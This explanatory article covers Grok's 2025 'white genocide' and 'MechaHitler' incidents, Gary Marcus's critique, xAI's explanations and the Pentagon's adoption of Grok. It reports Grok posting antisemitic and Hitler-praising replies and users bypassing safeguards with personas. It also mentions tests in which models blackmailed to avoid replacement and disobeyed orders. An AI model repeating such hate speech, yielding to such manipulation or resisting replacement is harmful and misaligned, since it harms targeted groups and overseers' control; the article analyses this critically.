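# Gary Marcus and xAI on Grok's "white genocide" and "MechaHitler" incidents

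## What Grok did in May and July 2025

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, an artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. Users can chat with it privately or get public replies from its account, @grok, on X, the social network Musk also owns. On May 14, 2025, it inserted remarks about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about baseball, pets and cartoons. On July 8, it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, took such episodes as evidence that language models are unreliable and that an owner can make one reflect his own views. xAI attributed both incidents to internal mistakes, and the dispute is about how much of Grok's behavior such mistakes can explain.

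### How Grok produces a reply

Grok runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns to predict what comes next in a text. During pre-training, the model learns from terabytes of encyclopedia articles, textbooks and forum posts until it can plausibly continue almost any passage. Post-training then turns it into an assistant with a particular character. Developers train it on examples of the answers they want, or have people score its answers and reinforce the ones that score well. According to X's help page for Grok, human reviewers called "AI Tutors" review and curate data sets for training. Engineers use the term "foundation model" for the trained model before they add a particular product's instructions and search tools.

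Post-training also teaches the model to follow a system prompt, as 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, explains in its documentary video *MechaHitler*. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer writes and the model receives before every user message. It may cover tone, forbidden subjects, or how to treat news sources.

When a user tags @grok in a post, the model replies in the same thread, drawing on the conversation and, when the software calls for it, on a live search of public X posts and the web. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) dates this way of using Grok to March 7, 2025, and analyzes a random sample of 169,137 exchanges from then until late May. About 80 percent of the requests came inside existing threads. In more than half, users asked for information or for a check on some claim, often with a question as short as "Is this true?",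 so the model had to work out from the surrounding posts what "this" was.

xAI can intervene at nearly all of these points, at very different prices. Changing what the model learned in pre-training means training it again, and for Grok 3, the model of early 2025, xAI had started from scratch on a supercomputer that cost over a billion dollars. Post-training takes less computing power but a good deal of careful work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *No, Grok, No*, quotes a pseudonymous commentator, Roon, who put the basic requirement at thousands of examples of tasteful answers to touchy questions.

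Editing the system prompt takes almost no effort. A new prompt can change a chatbot's behavior quickly and without a full update, Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the AI-education nonprofit CivAI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. But the method is imprecise, because the edit doesn't change the model's internals and one sentence in the prompt can shift answers on subjects its writer never had in mind. Roon thought that a prompt that conflicted with the model's training would produce a bundle of contradictions. There are more controlled methods. In 2024 Anthropic, a rival developer, made its chatbot Claude obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge by finding the internal features that represented the bridge and amplifying them. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* contrasts that laborious procedure with simply editing a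 prompt.

A developer can also influence a model's answers through search, by changing which sources it retrieves or how much weight it should give them. Mowshowitz observes that when Grok bases an answer on a handful of pages, whoever controls those pages controls the answer, though there may be no one in particular who does.

The thread is the only part of Grok's input that xAI does not write, and on X it is often an argument. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million posts from conversations with @grok between March and October 2025 and found that users asked it to settle political disputes. They also found that users could get past its safety training without any technical trick, by asking for a persona or setting a tone that the replies then mirrored.

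### February and May 2025

xAI had already tried prompt edits as a way of stopping unwelcome answers. In February 2025 it added a patch to keep Grok from stating that Musk and President Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. Two days later came another, on misinformation. X users who asked Grok who spread the most of it, and had it display its "thought process", found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, confirmed the change and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not, he wrote, "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". According to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Babuschkin added that Musk had no part in it and that xAI had reverted the edit once users pointed it out.

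Grok's answers did not go back to what they had been. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April in which the bot no longer repeated its earlier criticism of the two men, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The outlet suspected other controls, such as further fine-tuning. A change in Grok's search results might have had a similar effect, and nobody outside the company could tell these explanations apart.

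For several hours on Wednesday, May 14, users who tagged @grok on all sorts of subjects got replies about South Africa. One user asked whether a figure for the salary of Max Scherzer, a pitcher for the Toronto Blue Jays, was correct. Grok's answer, which did not mention baseball, began "The claim of 'white genocide' in South Africa is highly debated" and went on to discuss farm murders and "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid song. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) recounts that when a baseball podcast asked for the statistics of another player, Gunnar Henderson, Grok supplied them and then continued with a monologue about attacks on white farmers.

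Reporters could reproduce the fault almost at will. For Gizmodo's *Grok AI Is Replying to Random Tweets With Information About 'White Genocide'*, a journalist searched X for the word "puppy", found a comedy writer's year-old photograph of his dog, and replied to it with "@grok is this true?" Grok replied with a paragraph that set farm-murder figures from AfriForum, an Afrikaner lobby group, against official data and court findings, and ended by saying the truth "remains unclear". It gave sensible answers to the same question under a famous joke post about a household budget with $3,600 for candles, and to a question about a recent magazine article. X later deleted many of the South Africa replies.

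"White genocide" is a conspiracy theory among neo-Nazis and white supremacists, who believe that nonwhite people, often directed by Jews, are exterminating white people around the world. In the South African version, the victims are white farmers. The claim is false. Farmers of all races have died in attacks there, and Czopek reports no evidence that the state sponsored or organized killings of white farmers. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had been promoting the idea for months. In March he complained that the established media never mentioned white genocide there. In the week of the incident, he shared a post about a roadside field of white crosses, each supposedly representing a murdered white person. The post had 43 million views by the time Gizmodo wrote about it. The subject was also in the news because the first group of white South Africans admitted as refugees under a Trump administration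 program had arrived in the United States two days before the incident.

Grok's replies often differed from Musk's view, however. Many called the matter "complex" or "debated" and presented both positions, which lends a false claim some respectability without endorsing it. Others contradicted Musk outright. Grok replied under his post about the crosses that the monument honored victims of all races. Grok had debunked white genocide for one user in March, and when that user asked that same Wednesday whether anything had changed, Grok answered that no credible evidence supported the claim.

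Several replies stated that Grok had been instructed to treat white genocide as real and "Kill the Boer" as racially motivated, and one gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what purported to be the text of the instruction. Such statements are weak evidence. An LLM answers a question about its own instructions as it answers any other, by predicting plausible text, and a user who asks whether somebody told it to say this has already suggested a plausible answer. The system prompt is part of the model's input, so a reply may reproduce it correctly, but a reader cannot tell whether the text was copied or invented. Grok can also find other people's guesses through live search on X and repeat them as facts about its own instructions. Marcus wrote in *Has Grok lost its mind and mind-melded with its owner?* that he was not sure how seriously to take Grok's claim, although it would have helped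 his argument. The February instruction did turn out to be real, but only Babuschkin's confirmation established that.

In response to the May incident, xAI began publishing @grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so outsiders could see at least some of what the company changed in July.

### June and July 2025

In June a user asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent in the United States since 2016. Grok answered that right-wing violence had been more frequent and more deadly, which studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. On June 21 he wrote that he would use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain it on the result. The same day he asked X users to post things "that are politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" for use in training. Their posts included claims that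 secondhand smoke is not real, that Michelle Obama is a man, and that COVID-19 vaccines had killed millions. It is unclear whether any of this material was used to train Grok. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Read mentions the theory that it was, but notes that retraining is slow and expensive.

On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved @grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference. They did over the weekend, but the new replies did not all lean the same way politically. In *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, The Verge reported replies claiming that Jewish executives dominate the Hollywood studios and slip "anti-traditional" themes into films. Other replies it reported blamed Trump's and Musk's cuts to the weather service for deaths in that weekend's floods in Texas.

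xAI added new lines to the published system prompt only afterwards, at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday, July 6. In the May version, it had warned Grok against deferring automatically to mainstream authority or media. It now instructed Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. A tester, Wyatt Walls, noticed that xAI had also removed lines urging caution about X posts and web search results. The Hollywood replies came before the published change, so the new lines alone cannot explain them unless xAI was using those lines before it published them. The Verge allowed that xAI might have made other changes without publishing them.

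On Tuesday, July 8, users in Poland who asked Grok about national politics got obscene abuse of politicians. Later, at about 8 a.m. in California, an X account under the name Cindy Steinberg rejoiced at the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. It was a troll account with stolen photographs and a surname that its owner had evidently picked to sound Jewish. When users tagged @grok, it identified a woman in a screenshot as Steinberg, called her a "radical leftist" and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say." When people asked what the phrase, an antisemitic meme, meant, Grok said that Steinberg was an Ashkenazi Jewish name and produced a string of stereotypes. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced what appears to be the video in the screenshot to a 2021 TikTok post, and the woman seems to have had nothing to do with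 the account.

Screenshots spread, and far-right users joined in. One told Grok to pick someone from 20th-century history who could best handle "this problem". "Adolf Hitler, no question," Grok replied, and when asked a further question it recommended rounding people up and putting them in camps. Elsewhere it denied the Holocaust death toll. Users also got Grok to write violent rape fantasies about Will Stancil, a left-wing commentator, and to suggest ways of breaking into his home. A user also introduced the name "MechaHitler", which belongs to an enemy in the video game *Wolfenstein*. Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which a user offered Grok a choice between that name and a Jewish-themed one, and thinks it is only a bit of a stretch to say that Grok proclaimed itself MechaHitler. Grok used the name freely in later replies, accepting a user's "fealty" in one, and later still called the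 whole thing satire.

xAI disabled text replies at 3:13 p.m. California time, a little over seven hours after the Steinberg thread began. For a while @grok answered with images only, and then it stopped doing that. The same day xAI took the line about politically incorrect claims out of the prompt, and that evening a post on the @grok account announced that the company was removing the "inappropriate posts".

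Most of what the public saw of July 8 was screenshots chosen for shock value. Mowshowitz grants that the examples were cherry-picked and partly engineered, since thousands of users had unlimited attempts and a message to Grok can carry instructions that a screenshot does not show. Grok was also inconsistent, praising Hitler when baited and calling him a genocidal monster when the same user followed up. This does not make the replies harmless or invented, but they cannot show how often an ordinary question got such an answer, and the deletions have since made that hard to establish. 80,000 Hours suggests that sharing the worst replies may even have produced more of them, because if Grok searched X while composing its answers, it would have found those replies and continued in the same character.

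According to all the reports Mowshowitz had seen at the time, the private Grok chat did not behave this way. This suggests the cause was specific to @grok, whether its prompt, its searches, the threads it answered in, or the version of the model behind it. The model version is a plausible cause because there were signs that xAI had quietly deployed its next model, Grok 4, on X that weekend, a few days before the official launch on July 9.

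## Marcus's argument: an unreliable machine in one owner's hands

Marcus began writing about Musk and Grok three months before the "white genocide" replies. He had testified to the US Senate about AI in May 2023, and in 2024 he published a book, *Taming Silicon Valley*, warning that technology oligarchs would take over unless citizens protested loudly. His 2025 posts make two charges that may not be compatible: that Musk is trying to turn Grok into a propaganda tool, and that nobody, including Musk, can get a language model to reliably do what its makers want.

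### The propaganda charge

Marcus began making this argument in mid-February 2025, the day before xAI announced Grok 3, after Musk shared a screenshot of what looked like Grok's savage opinion of The Information, a technology news site. In *Elon Musk’s terrifying vision for AI*, Marcus called it terrifying that the richest man in the world had built a model that "spouts propaganda in his image". He worried less about blatant bias than about the kind people don't notice, and he cited Cornell Tech experiments in which slanted autocomplete suggestions shifted attitudes. He also criticized Grok's reliability, complaining that Grok 2 couldn't draw a properly labeled picture and that Musk wanted to push such systems on the public anyway.

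The screenshot was probably not real Grok output. Marcus had put "allegedly" in a footnote at the time, and had noted that Grok 2 gave a much milder answer. In May he wrote that he was no longer sure Grok had said it and that Musk might have faked it. By June he was calling it Musk's fantasy, because nobody could reproduce it and Grok 3 gave him something close to the consensus view. This doesn't prove the screenshot was fake, since a model can answer the same question differently on different days, and a hidden instruction can make it produce a rant about almost anything. But without the screenshot, the February post contains no evidence that Musk had already succeeded. When Marcus quoted the post in June, he made the claim much weaker by changing "has built" to "[was trying to build]".

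Marcus's post on the May incident is short, and he seems to have written it before xAI had explained anything. He suspected Musk because of the order of events. Musk had started talking a lot about white genocide, and then the topic kept appearing in Grok's replies. Marcus reasoned that if Musk couldn't get what he wanted from Grok in February, he had "presumably continued to try". That gave Musk a motive, but Marcus had no evidence about who had changed what. He cared more about the general conclusion that powerful people will sooner or later use LLMs to shape what others think. That could be true even if Musk had done nothing to Grok that week.

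Musk's announcement in June that he would rewrite the corpus of human knowledge gave Marcus firmer evidence of Musk's intentions. In a post that opens with the line from *1984* about controlling the past, Marcus explained why an owner might do this. LLMs need so much text that every developer uses nearly everything it can scrape from the internet. Their models therefore learn from much the same text and come out with similar opinions, usually bland ones near the middle, perhaps with a slight liberal lean. Grok was maybe a little closer to the center than its rivals, and nowhere near as far right as Musk. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, could shift its opinions but would probably make it less accurate. An owner who wants his model's opinions to differ sharply from those of other models has a reason to change the text it learns from.

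Marcus's argument explains well why Grok kept contradicting its owner, but it is little help in predicting what came next. The edits xAI published on July 6 were a few lines in the system prompt, and Marcus had mentioned prompting only in passing.

Marcus did not think the danger was limited to Musk. He expected Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta to try the same thing, pointed out that Chinese law already requires models to follow the Party line, and thought it conceivable that the US government would pressure companies too. He wrote that LLMs could easily become "the most potent form of mind control ever invented".

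### The reliability charge

Marcus made his general case against the technology the same month in *LLMs*, which collected recent failures from several companies' models. ChatGPT had pretended to read a writer's essays through links she sent, and had made up their contents. Another model did so badly at a coding task that it offered to kill itself. In Anthropic's tests of models from many developers, some resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals, and they often disobeyed direct commands not to do so.

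He warned readers against taking any of this as evidence of character. In his view, an LLM doesn't lie, because it has no intentions. It predicts text that fits the context, and much of that text is false. A developer's instructions are just more context, so the model doesn't reliably follow them. Anthropic's system prompt told Claude not to help with biological weapons, but users could still coax it into doing so.

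Marcus gave a clearer example later that year in *The Computer Scientist* (2025), an episode of The Atlantic's podcast Autocracy in America with the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov. He said that when he asked a model whether a queen may jump over a knight, it correctly said no, but that a recent model would make such moves in an actual game. Marcus argued that the model could repeat the rule but had no internal picture of the board to apply it to. If he is right, writing "be truthful" into a system prompt doesn't guarantee truthfulness, even from a model that can define the word.

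Marcus wrote in the June post that "even Elon can't" control these systems. He cited the fact that Musk had called Grok's output shameful the night before, after it didn't respond as Musk wanted.

The examples show that such failures happen, but not how often. The most alarming ones came from tests that researchers had designed to leave the model few options. Marcus reported Anthropic's caveat that it had not yet seen this behavior in real use, and emphasized the word "yet".

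Marcus saw four ways forward. Society could hope that more data and longer prompts would make LLMs honest. It could shut LLMs down until the problems were solved, which he thought had almost no chance of happening. It could make companies pay for major harms, though California's governor had vetoed a bill meant to make them pay for catastrophic ones, and Congress was considering a measure to keep states from regulating AI. Or researchers could build a different kind of AI that follows instructions. He put his hope in this last option, but complained that few investors would fund a new architecture while they could make quick money from LLMs.

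### The July post

In a May debate with host Liron Shapira on the podcast *Doom Debates*, Marcus had argued that AI was very unlikely to wipe out humanity because people are genetically varied, spread across the planet and resourceful. He expected catastrophes, mainly from bad actors with powerful tools, but thought most could be stopped well short of extinction.

In mid-July, a few days after xAI gave its account of the "MechaHitler" episode, Marcus announced that he had changed his mind in a post titled *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*. "P(doom)" is the field's slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

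Marcus listed eleven conditions that together might be enough to "really screw up the planet". They describe a person with global power, influence over what people read and hear, devoted followers, leverage over governments, a physical presence in many countries and a desire for military contracts. The person is also impulsive, disregards norms, and is either malicious or recklessly indifferent to humanity. Finally, the person has an AI with a great deal of power, though it needn't be very smart, and has poor control over it. Marcus thought Musk fitted the description. His argument is mostly about the person, since only two of the eleven conditions concern the AI.

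Marcus based his charge of indifference on a remark Musk made at the launch of Grok 4 on July 9. Musk said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the other possibility, since he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". In *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, Hetzner (2025) stressed that Musk expected a good outcome. Marcus took the remark as close to an admission that Musk doesn't know how to control his own AI. It doesn't go that far, because it is about how AI in general will turn out. It does fit the charge of indifference, especially since Musk warned in 2014 that AI developers were "summoning the demon".

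Marcus's evidence that xAI had poor control of Grok was the events of that week and the company's own explanation of them. xAI blamed three lines in Grok's instructions, including one telling it to "follow the tone and context" of the user (quoted in Willison, 2025). Marcus reasoned that if a few small changes can have such large and unforeseen effects, xAI must be using "trial-and-error" for alignment, the work of getting a system to behave as its developers intend. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on xAI's explanation being true. Anyone who suspects the company of covering for a deliberate push to the right can't also use that explanation as proof of incompetence. Marcus did not press that suspicion here, though he found it scary that Musk was promising to train the next model on more selective data and that Grok sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering.

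Marcus also conceded in this post, though he had not in June, that "none of this is inevitable in LLMs," which shifts much of the blame from the technology to xAI. He wrote that most other major models did not praise Hitler, at least not without a much more determined effort to get around their safeguards.

To assess xAI's conduct, Marcus drew on Samuel Marks, an Anthropic employee who disclosed his conflict of interest and argued that developers should find out about such behavior before they release a model. By then, developers commonly had testers try to provoke bad answers (red-teaming) and published a model card, a document that describes a model's tests and known weaknesses. Marcus concluded that xAI had either skipped these checks or done them badly, though he didn't know which. He added that the industry's usual checks were unlikely to be enough in any case, because he didn't see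 how training data alone could align a system that cannot represent moral principles and reason about them.

So he called for binding regulation, liability for harm, audits, malpractice standards and international treaties. He quoted Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an MIT professor who had also called for going beyond voluntary standards. Marcus had long wanted such laws. On the podcast The Deep View in 2024, he recalled that much of the talk on the day of his Senate testimony had been about social media, where the Senate "waited too long". He was not optimistic, having written only weeks earlier that the United States would almost certainly not hold AI companies accountable anytime soon. He also has a stake in his preferred technical remedy, since he says he would like to work on better approaches to alignment himself, given the right funding.

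His new estimate was "maybe 3%", which he called much higher than a month earlier but still lower than most people's in the industry. He showed no calculation, and the number is best read as a sign that he now took the possibility seriously. It is also a little unclear what the number measures, because the post begins with literal extinction and ends with an AI that causes "significant harm to the world", which is far more likely.

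Marcus gave good reasons for keeping the figure low. Musk had almost no chance of getting his billion robots this decade, his political influence was shrinking, and Grok was hardly smart enough to plan a takeover. By Marcus's own account, several of the eleven conditions were only partly met.

### Grok at the Pentagon

On the morning Marcus was drafting the July post, the Washington Post reported that the Defense Department had begun using Grok. The department had awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. Marcus feared that LLMs might eventually command drones and even nuclear weapons.

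Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the contract that September. She shared some of Marcus's objections, citing Grok's misinformation, its antisemitic posts and its apparent lack of customary safety filters, according to her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok”* (2025). She also objected to the procurement. A former Pentagon contracting official had said that the award to xAI "came out of nowhere", although the department had spent months looking at xAI's rivals. *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* (2025), a press report that her office reposted, adds that xAI had not been in the running before March. Musk had also had access to sensitive contracting and security data while he worked for the government, and Warren saw no sign that the contract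 limited his use of such data. She asked whether officials had discussed the award with Musk during his government service, what work xAI would do, and who would answer for any failures that Grok caused.

The department went on to use Grok more. In January 2026 Hegseth said that military AI should operate without "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications" and "will not be woke", according to NPR's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026). Grok also joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, a site for the department's own workforce, as Lopez reported in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. (The administration now calls the department the Department of War.)

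In February the Pentagon signed an agreement that gave Grok access to classified systems. Warren wrote again on March 16. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk’s Grok* (2026) cites reports that the National Security Agency had found security problems in Grok that other models didn't have, and that the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI had stepped down after internal memos about Grok's safety got little attention. Warren asked what assurances xAI had given and whether anyone had evaluated them. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with several companies to put their models on classified networks, partly to "augment warfighter decision-making". The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) notes that one of the companies was SpaceX, which by then included xAI.

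Marcus was right that the armed forces would adopt Grok in spite of its record. It is less clear whether Grok has done any damage there. Warren's complaints are about risks and missing assurances, and rely heavily on press reports.

Marcus returned to military AI in February 2026, when the administration was pressing Anthropic for unrestricted use of its models. In *Code Red for Humanity?*, Marcus (2026) argued that no generative AI, not just Grok, was reliable enough for life-or-death decisions. He cited a study by Keith Payne in which several models faced simulated nuclear crises and, according to the press account he relied on, chose the nuclear option in 95 percent of cases. A war game is weak evidence of how an officer would use a model's advice, but Marcus was objecting mainly to weapons with no human in the loop. He was still complaining about reliability in September 2026, when he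 disputed Musk's latest forecast of superhuman AI. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) listed not making things up among the things that people usually manage and machines struggle with.

### How the two charges fit together

Marcus never set out his case as a formal argument. Put together from the posts, it runs roughly as follows:

- Chatbots can change people's opinions without their noticing.
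- The owner of a chatbot can try to slant what it tells people, and Musk has said that he wants to change what Grok learns from.
- Nobody can reliably control what an LLM says or does.
- Companies and governments are giving LLMs more and more power anyway, including in the military.
- No law forces developers to test their models properly or to pay for the harm they cause.
- Therefore LLMs are likely to do serious harm, by someone's design or by accident, unless governments regulate them and researchers find something better.

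Marcus's argument has a difficulty, because if Musk can't control Grok, he seems unlikely to be able to use it to control what people think. There is also a risk that anything Grok says will be taken to support the argument, since sounding like Musk counts as manipulation and contradicting him counts as unreliability.

Marcus doesn't address this directly, but his posts contain most of an answer. In a note at the end of the *1984* post, he wrote that Musk's plan was probably harder than Musk expected, because the internet is too big to rewrite by hand and automating the job to Musk's satisfaction would be difficult. He added that a model trained on doctored text might do worse on other tests, which Musk might not accept. Marcus can therefore accuse Musk of trying without believing that he will get exactly what he wants. In the conversation with Kasparov, Marcus said that he worried less about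 malicious machines than about malicious people and accidents. A single badly controlled system can allow both deliberate misuse and accidents.

An owner may also have only partial control over a model, able to push it in some direction but not to decide how far it goes or what else changes. Attempts at steering would then tend to overshoot and affect unrelated answers. Grok's answering a baseball question with farm murders looks a lot like that, but an honest mistake could look the same, so the two incidents can't settle the matter by themselves.

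This answer creates a problem for Marcus, because the propaganda he fears most is subtle, and subtle propaganda requires fine control of the model. An owner without that control gets output like "MechaHitler", which everyone notices and his engineers have to switch off by the afternoon. For the February warning to come true, Musk would need a much more obedient Grok than the one Marcus describes in June and July.

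Marcus's concession that none of this is inevitable causes a similar problem. In June he had written that nobody in the industry had a clue how to stop models from misbehaving. If most of xAI's competitors could keep their chatbots from praising Hitler in ordinary use, they had some control, and ordinary care would have prevented much of what happened in July. That strongly supports mandatory testing and liability, but it gives less support to his claim that the way out is to replace LLMs altogether, because that claim depends on the failures that careful developers still can't prevent.

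## xAI's explanations and how well they hold up

xAI explained both incidents within days. In May it blamed someone who had broken its rules, and in July an update that had loaded old instructions by mistake. Marcus built his charge of trial and error on the July explanation, so it matters whether that explanation is true and how much it leaves out.

### The May statement

The day after the South Africa replies, xAI announced that someone had changed @grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing the bot to give "a specific response on a political topic". The change bypassed the company's review process and violated its "internal policies and core values", according to the statement in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from editing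 prompts without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

This fits what users saw, since a line in the system prompt can affect answers on any subject. The software engineer Sean Goedecke thinks an employee very likely added a line about white genocide without realizing that Grok would raise the subject everywhere. According to Platformer, two computer scientists had already suspected the prompt. One of them, Mark Riedl, told 404 Media that faulty fine-tuning was another possible cause, but that if the prompt was to blame, xAI had released the change "without sufficient testing".

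xAI did not say who had made the change or why. Neowin (2025) pointed out that it had not identified the person responsible, and VentureBeat found it imprecise about the technical details as well. It had been more forthcoming in February, when Babuschkin described the employee and cleared Musk, as Fortune reported. The May statement contains no such denial. Nor did xAI publish the offending instruction, which would have let people compare it with the text that Grok gave Tufekci.

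The early hour is little help in identifying who changed the prompt. Gizmodo (2025) worked out that it was 1:15 p.m. in Qatar, where Musk was about to land on a trip with Trump. Gizmodo added that it had no proof that Musk was involved, and that employees might have seen Grok fact-checking their boss and decided to help him. The prompt is therefore a good explanation of the replies, but we have only xAI's word that the change was unauthorized.

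On May 15 Grok also questioned whether six million Jews had died in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested a possible connection, since the text Grok gave Tufekci included an instruction to be skeptical of mainstream narratives. Four days later xAI still hadn't said whether the same edit was responsible.

### The July statement

xAI was much more specific in July. In a statement on July 12 it apologized for Grok's "horrific behavior" and traced it to an update, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, to code that runs before a post reaches the model. The update added a set of "deprecated" instructions, meaning ones that the company had retired, and they stayed active for 16 hours. A copy of the statement on the Dutch-language site *groks instructies* lists eleven of them. Several are innocuous, such as replying in the language of the post. Another calls Grok "maximally based", which is internet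 slang for saying what you think without caring who minds.

To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see what changed. It settled on three lines, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. The company described the lines' effects together, but each could plausibly have contributed.

- One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". This gave the model the character of someone who takes giving offense as a sign of honesty.
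- Another told it to understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them. In a thread of antisemitic jokes, that means an antisemitic tone. xAI also referred to this instruction as "follow the tone and context", which is a paraphrase of the line in its list.
- The last told it to reply "just like a human", keep things engaging and avoid repeating what the post already contained. Many of the humans in those threads were trolls. A bot that must add something new to an antisemitic hint can do so most easily by spelling it out.

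xAI concluded that the lines had made Grok put an engaging reply ahead of its "core values" and reinforce whatever views users had already expressed, including hate speech. Musk had given a similar diagnosis on July 9, when he wrote that the bot obeyed its users too readily and was too "eager to please and be manipulated".

The timing supports xAI's explanation. 11 p.m. in California is 8 a.m. in Poland, where users began getting obscene replies that morning. 80,000 Hours found that Grok was still answering such questions neutrally the day before. The private chat, which didn't use the bot's code, reportedly behaved normally throughout.

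xAI also had little apparent reason to do this on purpose less than 48 hours before its biggest product launch. Mowshowitz quotes one commentator who thought Grok had become aligned with Musk's own posts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, called that over-cynical, because a bot that called itself MechaHitler embarrassed Musk and alienated powerful people. Mowshowitz agreed, but suspected that what Musk did want was also fairly vile.

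80,000 Hours says that an unnamed engineer performed an "unintended action" on the live code, which goes slightly beyond the evidence. xAI wrote only that the update had triggered such an action, which may mean that the software did something its programmers hadn't expected. An accident of some kind is still the best explanation for what happened on July 8.

xAI's July 12 statement doesn't explain Grok's posts from the weekend before. By xAI's own timeline, Grok was making claims about Jewish executives in Hollywood more than a day before the old instructions were loaded, so something had already made it readier to repeat such ideas.

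### What became of the May promises

On the day of the statement, the independent AI researcher Simon Willison reported in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (2025) that the line about offending politically correct people did not appear anywhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. Anyone who had relied on GitHub to find out what @grok was following on July 8 would have been looking at the wrong text. Willison had made this mistake himself two days before the statement, when his best guess was that the published lines from July 6 were to blame.

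The omission doesn't show that xAI was hiding anything, because if the instructions loaded by accident, nobody knew there was anything to publish. But xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, so the public saw the prompt the company intended to run, which on that day differed from the one it was running. Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it went live. That would help only if the system recorded the complete text the model received, including anything other code had added.

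The stricter review may have failed for a similar reason. xAI had promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without permission, but as far as anyone knows, nobody edited it in July. The instructions came in through an update elsewhere. xAI also said that it normally tests @grok before release, including against "the distribution of personas on X". It didn't say whether this update bypassed those tests or the tests missed what a few trolls found within hours.

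The monitoring team's failure is harder to excuse. xAI said that it noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8 and began investigating immediately. By then @grok had been swearing about Polish politicians overnight in California, when a round-the-clock team should be most useful. The bot then kept posting until 3:13 p.m. xAI said it turned the bot off because of "increased abusive usage", a phrase that emphasizes the users' behavior.

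Afterwards xAI deleted the instructions, simulated the threads that had triggered Grok's behavior, and added more monitoring and pre-release checks. Outsiders had little basis for judging how good these measures were. At the time of the incident, xAI had published no safety research and, as far as 80,000 Hours could tell, employed two dedicated safety researchers. It launched Grok 4 without a model card, though in August it published a safety report that included work with outside evaluators.

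### Whether a prompt could have been enough

Many people doubted that a few sentences in a prompt could make a chatbot praise Hitler. The software developer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, called it "very credulous" to blame a prompt update, arguing that such a small change couldn't push other models into Nazism and rape fantasies. Mowshowitz was confident that the line about politically incorrect claims would not have had that effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Lacking a better explanation, he presumed that xAI had fine-tuned the model and that the prompt changes had contributed.

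Both objections came before xAI's July 12 statement and were about the published edit of July 6, which told Grok to make well-substantiated claims even if they were politically incorrect. In the July 12 statement, xAI blamed a different and considerably worse set of instructions, which told Grok to match the tone of whoever was talking to it. So the objections don't refute xAI's explanation, although they correctly rejected the most popular explanation at the time.

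Willison called Bicking's point astute and added that even if a prompt unlocked the behavior, the fact that it could do so suggests that xAI took a much looser approach to safety than other developers. His argument still holds after the correction. xAI's own description supports it, because if three sentences about style can make a model disregard its core values, its training hadn't instilled those values very firmly.

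The model might also have contributed in other ways. According to CBS News, Business Insider had found that xAI told its human tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" when they reviewed answers. X posts, and therefore Grok's training data, may also have become more hateful as the site relaxed its moderation. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, a researcher named Messing said this was possible but hard to establish without seeing the data. A gradual drift wouldn't explain an overnight change, but it could have left Grok with more hateful material for a bad prompt to bring out.

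xAI hasn't said when, or whether, it had used the "deprecated" instructions before. One of the eleven told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical" and did not blindly defer to mainstream authority. The same wording was in the prompt xAI published in May, as quoted in *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, and Grok did not call itself MechaHitler then. If xAI had also used the three lines blamed for the July incident in public without a similar disaster, something else must have changed by July. The most likely explanation would be the new model that xAI seems to have put behind @grok that weekend. But 80,000 Hours describes the instructions as a shelved version that xAI never meant anyone to see, in which case there may be no earlier public use to compare.

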